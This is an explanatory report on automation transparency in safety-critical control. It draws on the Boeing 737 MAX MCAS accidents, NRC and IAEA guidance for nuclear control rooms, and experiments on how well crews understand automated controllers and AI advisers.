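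The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Two flight control computers alternated from flight to flight, each using the sensor on its own side.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the second lowest of four categories, so it did not have to carry out the detailed failure analysis that might have exposed the dependence on a single sensor. Its simulator tests covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. The tests also left out the sensor failure and the alarms it would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would reverse each movement with the electric trim switches.

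Sensor failures were rare. Boeing counted 25 cases in 17 years, mostly due to these sensors, in which a 737 gave a false stall warning during or soon after take-off. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, so there was roughly one case per ten million flight hours. KNKT gives one in ten million as the limit on a sensor's chance of failing when a failure would be "hazardous", the next category up. By Boeing's figures, a single sensor was therefore about at the limit for a hazardous function, and KNKT notes that designers would generally use two.

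Boeing at first considered telling pilots more. Skraaning and colleagues recount that early design documents included a light to alert pilots if MCAS failed, which Boeing later merged with the failure light for an existing system called speed trim. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the omissions from the manual and the training, which Boeing had requested by email. Boeing's meeting minutes record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". This is quite direct evidence of a commercial motive. Skraaning and colleagues also consider it possible, though poorly documented, that the designers worried about showing pilots too much.

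Because of a software mistake, the pilots also lacked a message that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The certified design included the message, but as delivered it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the aircraft had entered service, decided that it didn't affect safety and scheduled the correction for the next software update. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s would have expected the message and could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

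### The Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults with the speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. An engineer offered photographs as proof that the installation test had succeeded, but KNKT found that they showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. As it lifted off, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and did not stop. After the flaps were retracted, the nose kept dropping. The first officer found the aircraft too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat called out that it was diving. The captain cut the electrical power to the stabiliser trim, switched it back on, saw the nose drop again and left the power off after that. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise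 the problem. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed.

The captain then reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a related warning light. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser and the switches that had saved the aircraft. KNKT attributes these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the failures had caused the effects he saw. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The only witness who could have reported the fault did not understand it well enough to describe it, so poor comprehensibility led directly to poor traceability.

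The next morning a different crew took off as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started again and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were fully in. The crew extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, then retracted them about three minutes after it had first activated. Over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the captain brought it back up with the trim switches. During this time the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and worked through it, but it did not deal with the stabiliser.

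The captain then asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming constantly. The first officer made only short corrections, which were too small to counter MCAS. The force on his control column reached 46 kilograms, but the aircraft still descended. It hit the sea about a minute after he took control, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT found several other problems, including poor communication between the pilots and the first officer's record of difficulty with handling. In a later simulator test described in South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the column became too heavy to move after only two activations that the pilot did not counter.

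### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Just after lift-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's speed and altitude displays began showing wrong values (official account: Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022).

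When the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. It then activated again, and the captain stopped it with the trim switches. The first officer twice suggested cutting the power to the stabiliser trim, and the captain agreed. They probably cut it 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. When MCAS activated a third time, it had no effect.

But the stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose-down, and the aircraft was accelerating. The bad sensor had also left the automatic throttle without valid commands. There was no alert, only a small label on the display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The aircraft exceeded its speed limit. With the electric trim off, the crew could move the stabiliser only with the hand-operated wheel. The first officer reported that the wheel wasn't working, perhaps because the force of the air at that speed made it too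 stiff to turn.

The pilots pulled on the column with an average force of about 43 kilograms for two and a half minutes. Then they apparently restored the power, and the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim commands. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time. The recordings stopped 23 seconds after that. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346. Skraaning and colleagues' figure of 364 seems to have two digits swapped.

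The Ethiopian investigators gave repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause of the crash, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed with the emphasis. It had already complained that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance, and it published further comments on the findings in NTSB (2023). The dispute affects how much a designer should expect of a crew, but it does not change the sequence of events.

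### Why the first crash did not prevent the second

Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin that linked a runaway stabiliser to false angle-of-attack readings and stressed the existing procedure for handling it. The FAA also issued an emergency directive. The industry knew enough to describe the failure, but the remedy relied on crews to respond better. MCAS still used one sensor and could still activate repeatedly.

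The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the trim, either because of the bulletin or because of their general training. This didn't save them, because the stabiliser was already far out of position and the aircraft was gaining speed. Regulators grounded the fleet only after this second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing and the regulators changed the aircraft. Traceability had helped to find the cause, but the first remedy didn't remove it.

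It is less clear how strongly the accidents support a design that lets operators see into the automation. Skraaning and colleagues think that seeing into MCAS could have helped the pilots tremendously, and the long delay on the flight to Jakarta supports them. Yet that crew survived without knowing about MCAS, helped by a third person in the cockpit, and the Ethiopian crew died more than four months after the bulletin. A good display might have shortened the confusion, but a second sensor would have prevented most of it. Skraaning and colleagues partly accept this, speculating that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, the sensors had been better maintained, and the cockpit had not overwhelmed the pilots with warnings.

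### Questions for choosing a design

In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on choosing between seeing-into and seeing-through designs, and little on applying either one. More recent work mainly helps designers apply them. Mumaw's list is for designers who have already decided to show operators something. Bye's advice to start from what the user needs is sensible, but it isn't a rule for choosing between the two designs.

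The accidents suggest four questions a designer could ask. The questions about failure and inputs are based on work by Skraaning and colleagues, though that work doesn't present them as a test. The questions about time and override are inferred from the accident reports.

One test for whether to hide a function from operators is whether it can fail without the crew having to act. Skraaning and colleagues associate hidden automation with fail-safe functions, and they say Boeing wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe. Stability control in a car passes the test because the car remains drivable if it fails. The designer has to apply the test to the function as finally installed. Boeing's simulator tests covered less than a quarter of the stabiliser movement that MCAS could eventually command.

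The speculation about a hidden MCAS with several sensors raises the question of how independent the inputs are. In a nuclear plant, counting the instruments is not enough to answer it. Three level sensors that share one pressure line can all give the same wrong reading if the line leaks, and a controller that compares them will not detect the error.

How much operators should see depends partly on how much time they have to respond. If nobody could respond in time, an elaborate display won't help and the function has to be safe by itself. If the crew has minutes, the display should help them use that time. Designers tend to be optimistic about how quickly people will respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The pilots did pull back on the column about that quickly, but one crew took 38 seconds to cut the power to the trim, another took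 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and the crew of flight 610 never did.

The crew needs to be able to override the function and then recover. Skraaning and colleagues point out that operators who can see what automation is doing cannot necessarily control it, and Mumaw includes how to intervene among the things an interface should convey. Recovery is the harder requirement. On Flight 302, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric trim, which was the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. An operator who takes the level controller out of service must still be able to move the feedwater valve.

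How much operators should see can differ between parts of the same system. Operators don't need a continuous display of the protection system's logic, because they could not act in its place, but they do need to see that it has acted and whether a channel has failed. It makes more sense to show the inner workings of the level controller, because operators may have to take over from it within minutes and need to compare its inputs to know whether they should.

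For the AI adviser, the answers suggest a translucent design with the raw readings close at hand. The adviser cannot be fail-safe in the way stability control is, because the crew always has to act on its advice or reject it. The crew can easily reject advice, but it is hard to know when they should, especially if the adviser and the crew's displays draw on the same sensors. If a faulty gauge leads the adviser to diagnose a low water level, a crew that checks the diagnosis against that gauge will wrongly confirm it. Skraaning and colleagues know of no way to settle such a design on paper, and want designers to test it with people in realistic conditions.

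## Designing automation whose behaviour operators can predict

Two official documents help designers most in deciding what to show on the screen and how the automation should behave before a crew tries out such a design. NRC staff review control rooms against the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), and the IAEA's *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives broader advice to designers and regulators. Neither document is binding. NRC reviewers can accept a design that departs from the criteria, and the IAEA expects designers to also consult more detailed industry standards.

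### What the display has to convey

An operator who supervises a controller should be able to say what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A full display for the steam generator's water-level controller might contain the following (the values are invented).

| Information | What the crew might see |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Hold level at 50 per cent |
| Mode | Automatic, using level, steam flow and feedwater flow |
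| Action in progress | Feedwater valve opening, now at 62 per cent |
| Reason | Steam flow has risen by 8 per cent |
| Limits | Valve moves no faster than 2 per cent a second |
| Remaining margin | Feedwater flow can rise by another 15 per cent |
| Next action | Valve stops when feedwater flow matches steam flow |
| Return of control | Alarm and manual control if a flow sensor fails; operator can take over at any time |

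The NRC uses the same kind of controller to explain why the goal matters. If operators can see the band in which the controller should keep the level, they can recognise a level outside that band as a possible fault. The agency also wants the display to show the controller's inputs and their quality.

The mode can determine which way the valve moves. Flow meters are inaccurate at low power, so level controllers commonly start with the level alone and add the two flow measurements as power rises. During swell, a controller using all three measurements opens the valve, while one using only the level starts to close it. An operator who is mistaken about the mode will expect the valve to move in the wrong direction.

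The IAEA recommends that designers identify what operators need to know about when a function is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose or ending. A function can operate without achieving its purpose. For example, a feedwater pump can run against a closed valve and deliver no water, so a "pump running" light is not enough to show that water is flowing.

Operators should be able to see the reason for an automated action on request. The NRC says in its guidelines that operators will not use automation if they cannot understand the basis for what it does. *Adaptive Automation* (2020), a research letter for the NRC by O'Hara and Higgins, points out that operators can also trust automation too much, so the NRC's claim is too simple. O'Hara also co-wrote the guidelines, so the two documents are not independent.

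Eight lines for every controller would give the crew too much to read. The NRC recommends a hierarchy of displays, with the overall status readable at a glance on the top display and the detail on lower ones. For the level controller, the goal, mode and margin probably belong at the top, and the reason can be one click away. Messages should interrupt the crew only if they need immediate attention.

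Some of the official advice is much harder to follow for an AI adviser. The NRC suggests a colour code for how reliable the automation is in the current situation: green when conditions match those it was designed for, yellow when they start to deviate, and red when operators can no longer rely on it. A designer can do this for the level controller because its valid range is in a specification. The valid range of a trained model may be unknown, and wrongly showing green would do more harm than showing no colour. The criteria for operator support systems also say that the system should list each rule it used and connect it to a conclusion, but a neural network has no list of rules to show. These criteria date from 1994, and O'Hara and Higgins trace them mainly to American defence guidance from 1990, when operator support systems ran on written rules.

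### How control returns to the crew

Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected when the plane's airspeed sensors failed, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. According to the accident report that O'Hara and Higgins quote, the failure completely surprised the pilots, and they probably never understood that they had only lost their airspeed readings.

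The NRC recommends notifying operators before an automatic change of mode, early enough for them to adjust if their own tasks will change, and again when it happens. Advance notice is possible when a controller is approaching a known boundary, such as the power level at which it switches inputs, but not when a sensor fails without warning. In that case the designer has to make the first minute after the failure easy for operators to handle. The controller can hold the valve where it is, display which sensor failed and start manual control from the current valve position, so that taking over does not itself disturb the level.

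### A tank that looks normal

The automation's remaining margin deserves more attention than it usually gets. The NRC's criteria for automation displays have no separate item for it, but they do mention a leaking tank. As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the level stays correct and operators may not notice the leak.

Suppose a tank with a surface area of 10 square metres receives and discharges 50 kg of water a second, and the controller can raise the inflow to at most 60 kg/s. A leak of 5 kg/s removes 0.3 cubic metres a minute, so with a fixed inflow the level would fall by 3 cm a minute. But the controller raises the inflow to 55 kg/s and restores the level. The level display then looks normal, although compensating for the leak takes up half of the spare inflow capacity.

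If the leak grows to 12 kg/s, the tank needs 62 kg/s to hold its level. The valve is already fully open at 60 kg/s, so the level falls by 1.2 cm a minute.

| Situation | Level | Inflow | Unused inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Steady | 50 kg/s | 10 kg/s |
| Leak of 5 kg/s | Steady | 55 kg/s | 5 kg/s |
| Leak of 12 kg/s | Falls 1.2 cm a minute | 60 kg/s | None |
| Leak of 2 kg/s, controller frozen | Falls 1.2 cm a minute | 50 kg/s | 10 kg/s |

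On a display that shows only the level, a large leak with a working controller looks the same as a small leak with a frozen one. Taking manual control does not help with the large leak, because the valve cannot open any further, so the crew has to find the leak or reduce the discharge. If the controller has frozen, an operator can stop the level from falling by opening the valve by hand. The NRC likewise says that when the level can no longer hold, operators must quickly find out whether the fault is in the automation or in the equipment it controls.

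The lost capacity matters even while the level is steady. A routine rise in discharge to 58 kg/s would be manageable without the leak, but with 5 kg/s leaking, holding the level would take 63 kg/s of inflow. That is more than is available, so the level would fall by 1.8 cm a minute.

An earlier alert could give the crew hours more to respond to a slow leak. Suppose the leak starts at zero and grows by 1 kg/s every hour, and the low-level alarm is set 30 cm below the target level. The level stays normal for ten hours, until the valve is fully open. The alarm sounds about 77 minutes later, when the tank has lost about 230 tonnes of water. An alert at half the valve's spare capacity would come after five hours and 45 tonnes. The IAEA advises designers to examine whether the interface shows gradual changes before a sudden disruption, for example with a predictive display. Two hours into this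 leak, such a display could show that the valve would be fully open in another eight.

A display of controller effort should compare inflow with discharge instead of showing the valve position by itself, because a harmless rise in discharge also raises inflow. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1 kg/s, the crew can't distinguish a leak of less than 2 kg/s from a measurement error. If the designer sets the alert threshold too low, the crew will learn to ignore the alert.

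### Making the behaviour itself predictable

A good display helps much less if the automation behaves erratically. Several rules make its behaviour easier to predict, but most of them reduce performance.

Designers should keep the number of modes small. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often miss them. They describe the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, in which three passengers died. The pilots thought that the automatic throttle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in a "hold" mode, so neither it nor the pilots were controlling the speed. Combinations of modes also multiply, so a crew that supervises three controllers with three modes each has 27 combinations to keep track of.

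The NRC sets no maximum number of modes, but it wants the current mode to be conspicuous. When the mode changes, the crew should learn how the automation will now behave, what this means for the plant and what they must do. They should also be able to find out easily what conditions caused an automatic change. If a designer finds it hard to write these explanations for a particular mode, that is a good reason to remove the mode.

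Fixed limits on a controller's response let operators predict the worst case even if they don't understand how the controller works. Suppose the tank's inflow can't change by more than 5 kg/s in a minute. A false reading can then move the level by at most 1.5 cm in the first minute, whatever the controller calculates. The NRC recommends slowing the effect of operators' mistaken inputs in this way, provided that the slower response does not harm safety, and the same reasoning applies to false sensor readings. However, the limit also slows the response to real faults. After a sudden leak of 8 kg/s, the inflow would take 96 seconds to match the leak, and the level would drop by nearly 4 cm.

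Operators also expect the same readings to produce the same response. Even ordinary controllers don't always do this, because most of them act on the accumulated error as well as the current one. While the tank's valve is fully open during the 12 kg/s leak, the error keeps accumulating. Suppose the level has fallen by 30 cm when the crew isolates the leak. The level then rises by 6 cm a minute and reaches its target after five minutes, but the controller keeps the valve open until the accumulated error has fallen enough. An operator who saw the valve still wide open with the level above target could reasonably conclude that the controller had failed. The usual remedy is to stop the accumulation whenever the valve reaches its limit.

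A controller that retunes itself creates a similar problem over a longer period. What operators learned about it in spring may no longer be true in autumn. If the plant needs such a controller, the designer could restrict retuning to announced occasions and let operators see the new behaviour on the simulator first.

Two automatic systems can also work against each other while each follows its own rules correctly. Suppose a leak-detection program closes an isolation valve in the tank's supply line. The level falls, so the level controller opens its own valve fully, but no water arrives. When an operator resets the program, the isolation valve reopens and 60 kg/s pours into the tank. The designer could prevent this by having isolation put the level controller on hold and by showing on both displays that isolation caused the hold. The IAEA recommends documenting the dependencies among plant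 functions, systems and their support systems. This should reveal many such conflicts on paper, but it is a lot of work because 20 automatic systems make 190 pairs, and groups of three would add many more combinations.

### Automation that changes its share of the work

So far the crew and the automation have each had a fixed job. Adaptive automation, O'Hara and Higgins' term for dynamic allocation, deliberately gives up this certainty by shifting tasks between them. For example, the automation might take over feedwater control while the crew deals with many alarms, then hand it back when the workload is low. This should even out the workload, and regular manual work should keep the crew's skills fresh and help them notice when the automation goes wrong.

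Some experimental evidence supports this. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which students supervised simulated drones and ground vehicles with no automation, with constant automation, or with adaptive automation that came on when their performance dropped. The students noticed the most changes on the map and reported the lowest workload with adaptive automation. Their situation awareness was better with automation than without, but not significantly better with adaptive automation than with constant automation.

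Other results give weaker support for adaptive automation or count against it. Wilson and Russell found that adaptive help improved performance by 50 per cent, but they compared it with no help at all, so constant help might have done just as well. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching between levels of automation harmed performance when students were already busy, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to help. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris and found that a switch in either direction disrupted their thinking, though the switches followed a schedule rather than the players' needs.

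O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but most of the participants were students, and few of the tasks resembled running a reactor. One that did was a simulated reactor shutdown, which Jou and colleagues gave to graduate students. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but the students were less aware of what was happening. In this experiment, too, the level of automation changed on a schedule, so it did not test adaptive automation as such.

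How predictable the automation is depends mostly on what triggers a change in it. An operator can command the change, or a plant event such as a reactor shutdown can trigger it, and in both cases the crew can know in advance what will happen. Researchers have also used poor performance, heart activity and brain activity as triggers. Operators cannot foresee when their heart rate will cross a threshold, and if the measurement hovers around that threshold, the automation may switch back and forth every few seconds. A short delay before each change and a gap between the thresholds for switching on and off both help.

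Operators seem to prefer controlling when the level of automation changes. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a simulated robot arm, participants preferred commanding the changes themselves to having their performance trigger them, partly because unexpected changes sometimes confused them. Kidwell and colleagues found that operators performed better and were more confident when they commanded the changes than when their performance triggered them, but they also had more work to do. People mostly want more automation when they are already busy, so some will decide that asking for it is not worth the extra work.

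Designers of the few nuclear examples have been cautious. The control system for normal operation in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lets operators choose between manual, advice-only and automatic levels. EDF, the French utility, built a simulator prototype that let operators choose how much of a procedure to automate, but never published an evaluation with data. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor developer NuScale in 2016, its designers planned to divide startup into sequences and have operators check each one before starting the next.

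The General Electric system also switches to manual by itself after a reactor shutdown, a turbine trip or another abnormal condition, so O'Hara and Higgins are not quite right to describe all of these systems as operator-commanded. The switch gives work back to the crew just when their workload jumps, which is the reverse of what adaptive automation is meant to do. It is justified because the system is designed for normal operation and should not continue outside it. But protecting the plant from automation operating beyond its limits can conflict with relieving the crew.

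The NRC wants adaptive systems to have roles that designers define in advance, to notify operators of a change early enough for them to override it, to explain what triggered it and to confirm that it has happened. A change triggered by brain activity could meet these criteria in principle, but the notices would interrupt a crew that the system had just classified as overloaded. On present evidence, operator commands and a few plant events written into the procedures look like better triggers for a reactor. Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed also favoured operator commands.

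### Procedures on a screen

Computer-based procedures raise the same questions in a more familiar form, because operators already know the paper version. The computer may only display the steps, or it may also check plant readings, decide whether a step's conditions hold, recommend the next step or operate the equipment. The NRC classifies each of these functions separately as manual, advisory, shared or automated. A single procedure can therefore combine automated monitoring with manual pump control, and operators have to know which functions are automated.

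Operators also have to know how the computer evaluates a procedure step. Suppose a step reads, "If steam generator level is above 20 per cent, reduce feedwater flow." The computer reads 24 per cent and marks the condition as met. An experienced operator would also ask whether the reading is due to swell and whether the other level sensors agree. The NRC calls this underspecification, meaning that the programmed logic is simpler than the judgement people apply to the same step. The computer can therefore follow the wording of the procedure correctly and still be wrong about the state of the plant. An operator can't notice this from a tick on the screen alone, so the display should show the reading, its source and the comparison that produced the tick.

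According to the NRC, the computer should analyse steps in a way consistent with how its users analyse them. Users should be able to check its assessment of the plant and override any of its conclusions. They should control the pace and, where the procedure permits, the order of the steps. If an operator departs from the computer's assessment, the alert should be only advisory, and training should make clear that disagreeing is allowed. This training matters because overriding a computer in front of colleagues, with every keystroke recorded, may take more confidence than turning a page in a paper procedure.

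The NRC also wants operators to acknowledge steps and recommendations, for example by pressing a key, so that they keep track of where they are in the procedure. This may work for ten steps, but by the fiftieth, operators may well press the key without reading. The criteria are more demanding at points where automation waits for permission to continue. There, the display should show the valid options, the consequences of each, and the information the crew needs to judge whether to continue. Designers could use fewer of these stops and put them where a wrong decision would be hard to reverse. Simulator trials could test whether this helps crews follow the procedure better.

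Finally, the computer can fail halfway through an emergency. The crew then needs a paper procedure that matches the computerised one in content and layout, and has to know which procedures were open, which steps were complete and which conditions still needed watching. Few people could reconstruct this from memory. The NRC suggests automatically printing a status sheet once a minute, so that the crew can pick up the latest one and continue on paper.

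## Testing whether crews understand the automation

A crew can misread the automation when it fails, even if the design meets every written criterion for displays, modes and procedures. The most direct way to check for this is to watch operators run a simulated plant. The test should establish whether they know what the automation is doing, can predict what it will do next, and can tell when to intervene.

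### Setting up a fair test

A full-scope simulator models the plant's main systems and reproduces the control room, so operators' actions have roughly the effects they would have in the real plant. The Norwegian institute IFE has three such simulators in its HAMMLAB laboratory at Halden. They represent a modern pressurised-water reactor, a Swedish boiling-water reactor and an imagined plant with 12 small reactors. Professional crews run the simulated plants while researchers control the scenario and watch from a gallery.

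Students are much easier to recruit than licensed operators, but they know neither the plant nor its procedures. To examine how much this matters, researchers for the NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control room tasks. They then checked the findings by collecting data from formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator, which few research groups do.

The scenarios have to include cases in which crews should do nothing. Suppose ten crews supervise the water-level controller with an old display. Nine take over when the level sensor fails, but eight also take over during ordinary swell. These crews have learned to distrust the controller without understanding it. If, with a new display, nine crews took over after the sensor failure and only one did during swell, the researchers would have good evidence that the new display helps crews tell the two apart.

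A sudden, complete loss of the automation is easy to program but tests little, because everyone notices it. A frozen controller, or one compensating for a leak, is harder to detect. Crews also learn during the experiment, so after one failed sensor they will suspect sensors for the rest of the day. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the failures, mixing in uneventful runs and randomising the order in which each crew uses the displays.

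Most experiments have too few crews to compare displays reliably. If crews miss a failure half the time with the old display and a quarter of the time with the new one, eight crews per display would produce about four misses against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having every crew use both displays makes the comparison more sensitive, because each crew is compared with itself. But a crew that has seen a failure with one display will not be surprised by it with the other.

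### Measuring understanding separately from performance

A crew can save the plant without understanding the automation, or understand it perfectly and act too late. Researchers therefore need several measures.

| Quantity | How researchers can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Response time; experts score the crew's actions | The crew may succeed by luck, or because the automation coped |
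| Understanding | Pause the simulator and ask what the automation is doing and will do next | Pauses interrupt the work, and questions give hints |
| Workload | Ratings, reaction time on a second task, heart measurements | The measures can disagree |
| Trust | Questionnaires | Opinions may not match behaviour |
| Reliance | Record when operators accept, check or override the automation | Behaviour does not reveal the reason for it |

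Asking operators to forecast what the automation will do is probably the best test of its predictability. Researchers could pause the simulator twenty seconds after a jump in steam flow and ask which way the feedwater valve will move. An operator who expects it to close misunderstands the controller, even if they have not touched anything yet.

How much operators trust an AI adviser can differ from how much they rely on it. An operator may rate it poorly but follow it because there is no time to work out an alternative, while another may praise it but still check every diagnosis. To test whether reliance is appropriate, researchers must make the adviser give bad advice in some runs and compare how often crews accept good and bad advice.

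Researchers have still not agreed on how to measure what a reactor crew understands. They usually call this understanding situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025) lists a talk on an "initial investigation" of situation awareness in nuclear process control, although Halden had been running experiments on automation since at least 1997.

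### Validating the whole control room

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing a plant's human factors work, puts the main crew test near the end of the design process. The applicant first checks the displays and controls on paper against the operators' tasks and the design guidelines. Then, in integrated system validation, crews use the complete control room, including its procedures and automation, to handle realistic scenarios on a simulator. The participants should resemble the plant's future operators, so the design engineers cannot stand in for them. The scenarios should cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The applicant decides in advance which results would count as a failure, then measures plant and crew performance, situation awareness and workload.

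Validation can show that a crew and a control room together kept the plant within its limits, but unlike an experiment that compares two displays, it doesn't normally show which part of the design produced that result. If the automation worked well in every scenario, the crew might have passed without understanding it at all. An applicant who wants evidence of comprehensibility has to include scenarios in which the automation behaves incorrectly, and ask the crew to explain what the automation was doing.

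Even a perfect result from a few crews proves little about rare mistakes. If eight crews all pass a scenario, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 31 per cent of similar crews would fail it. Validation is better at exposing bad designs than at showing that a good one is reliable, so what the applicant learns from each failed run matters more than the overall pass.

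### Three experiments with licensed crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019; in print 2021) reports three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators. These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence on transparent automation designs in a reactor control room.

The first two dealt with component-level automation, which acts on individual pieces of plant equipment. It includes interlocks, which block an action when it would be dangerous, programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence, and controllers, which regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep the plant within set operating values, and protections do the same for values that are critical to safety. The researchers made this automation's activity visible to the crews. Skraaning and Jamieson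 write that the results "appear to validate" the benefits of transparency for human performance.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out procedure steps that the crew would normally perform, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. This time the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about extending the principle from component-level automation to agent-oriented automation like this.

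The third experiment seems to be one run at Halden in 2009, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) call "complicated" in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent reactor power and did basic monitoring, and the operators helped when something failed. None of the operators were used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant. Besides transparency, the researchers varied the complexity of the scenarios, the overview displays and the staffing for several units.

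The missing benefit could have several explanations. One is that an automated agent's work is harder to display than a simple controller's. A crew can follow a level controller from three readings and a valve position, but to follow an automated procedure it needs to know the current step, the conditions the computer has checked and the reason for any pause. Another is that if the crew has to turn from the plant displays to a separate agent display, watching the agent takes attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, arguing that the displays in the 2009 experiment distracted the crews.

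The operators may also have been too new to this kind of automation to know what to look for on its display, and the result might have been different after a month of practice. So many other things changed in the same experiment that a modest benefit could also have gone undetected.

Finally, crews may have lost track of events too rarely for even an excellent display to help much. In the 2009 experiment, a process expert pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost track, and the researchers combined this record with performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. They classed crews as in the loop in 127 cases and probably out of it in 17. After specialists had examined those 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance under high automation had not occurred.

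The three experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the third differed from the others in its automation, its display and its crews' experience. A better comparison would show both kinds of automation on both kinds of display, to crews who had practised with each. Until someone runs it, the first two experiments support a detailed display for the water-level controller. They offer much weaker support for one for an AI adviser, which resembles the agent in the third experiment because it does part of the crew's thinking.

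### Tests of the agent transparency model

SAT, the three-level model for displaying what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, has been tested more than competing models. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the results up to 2020. Task performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but sometimes did not follow the predicted trend from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak or appeared on only some scales. One study found convincing effects on trust, but another found them only in particular blocks of the data.

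The results for situation awareness are the most disappointing, because the model is named after it. Three of the studies did not report any results for it, and a fourth, by Guznov and colleagues, found no effect. Selkowitz and colleagues found several of the predicted improvements but not others. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a baseline condition, because without one researchers can learn that level three is better than level one, but not whether either is better than an ordinary display.

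The review describes the effects that Selkowitz and colleagues found as small but gives their eta squared as 0.6 to 0.7, and both cannot be right. Eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in the results that goes with the experimental condition. By a common convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large, so 0.6 would be enormous for an experiment on displays. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, which would make the range 0.06 to 0.07, or medium. Selkowitz and colleagues' own paper is a safer source for the figure.

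Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to accept the model as validated, which still seems fair. The doubtful decimal makes little difference to that judgment, because even a large effect in one experiment would not make up for studies having implemented the same level differently.

### Results from ships and aircraft

Newer experiments in other fields have produced conflicting results, the most encouraging of them in shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, at four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. The result is more relevant to reactor crews than most because the participants were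 professionals judging a kind of situation they knew. But they only had to interpret the system's information, whereas a reactor crew also has to run the plant.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports experiments in which people did a simplified ship-collision task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, people whose instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In the second, showing an estimate of the aid's confidence with each recommendation brought no benefit. Before crews first use an AI adviser, a plant could teach them which information it uses and which it ignores. The first result suggests that this inexpensive measure is worth testing, although the task was very different from control-room work.

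*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, found that US Army pilots did worse with transparent displays, which showed the automation's state and reasons. The 24 pilots performed four computer tasks at once while adaptive automation took over some of the work. Sessions varied in whether the display was transparent and in whether the pilot chose when to hand over a task or the system forced the change.

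The transparent display increased workload considerably (η² = 0.35). Pilots without it scored higher on comprehension and on projecting what would happen next (η² = 0.29). Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust. The handover method mattered more. Pilots kept a much better understanding of the situation (η² = 0.58) and relied on the automation more appropriately when they controlled the handover themselves. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanation by default and showing it on demand.

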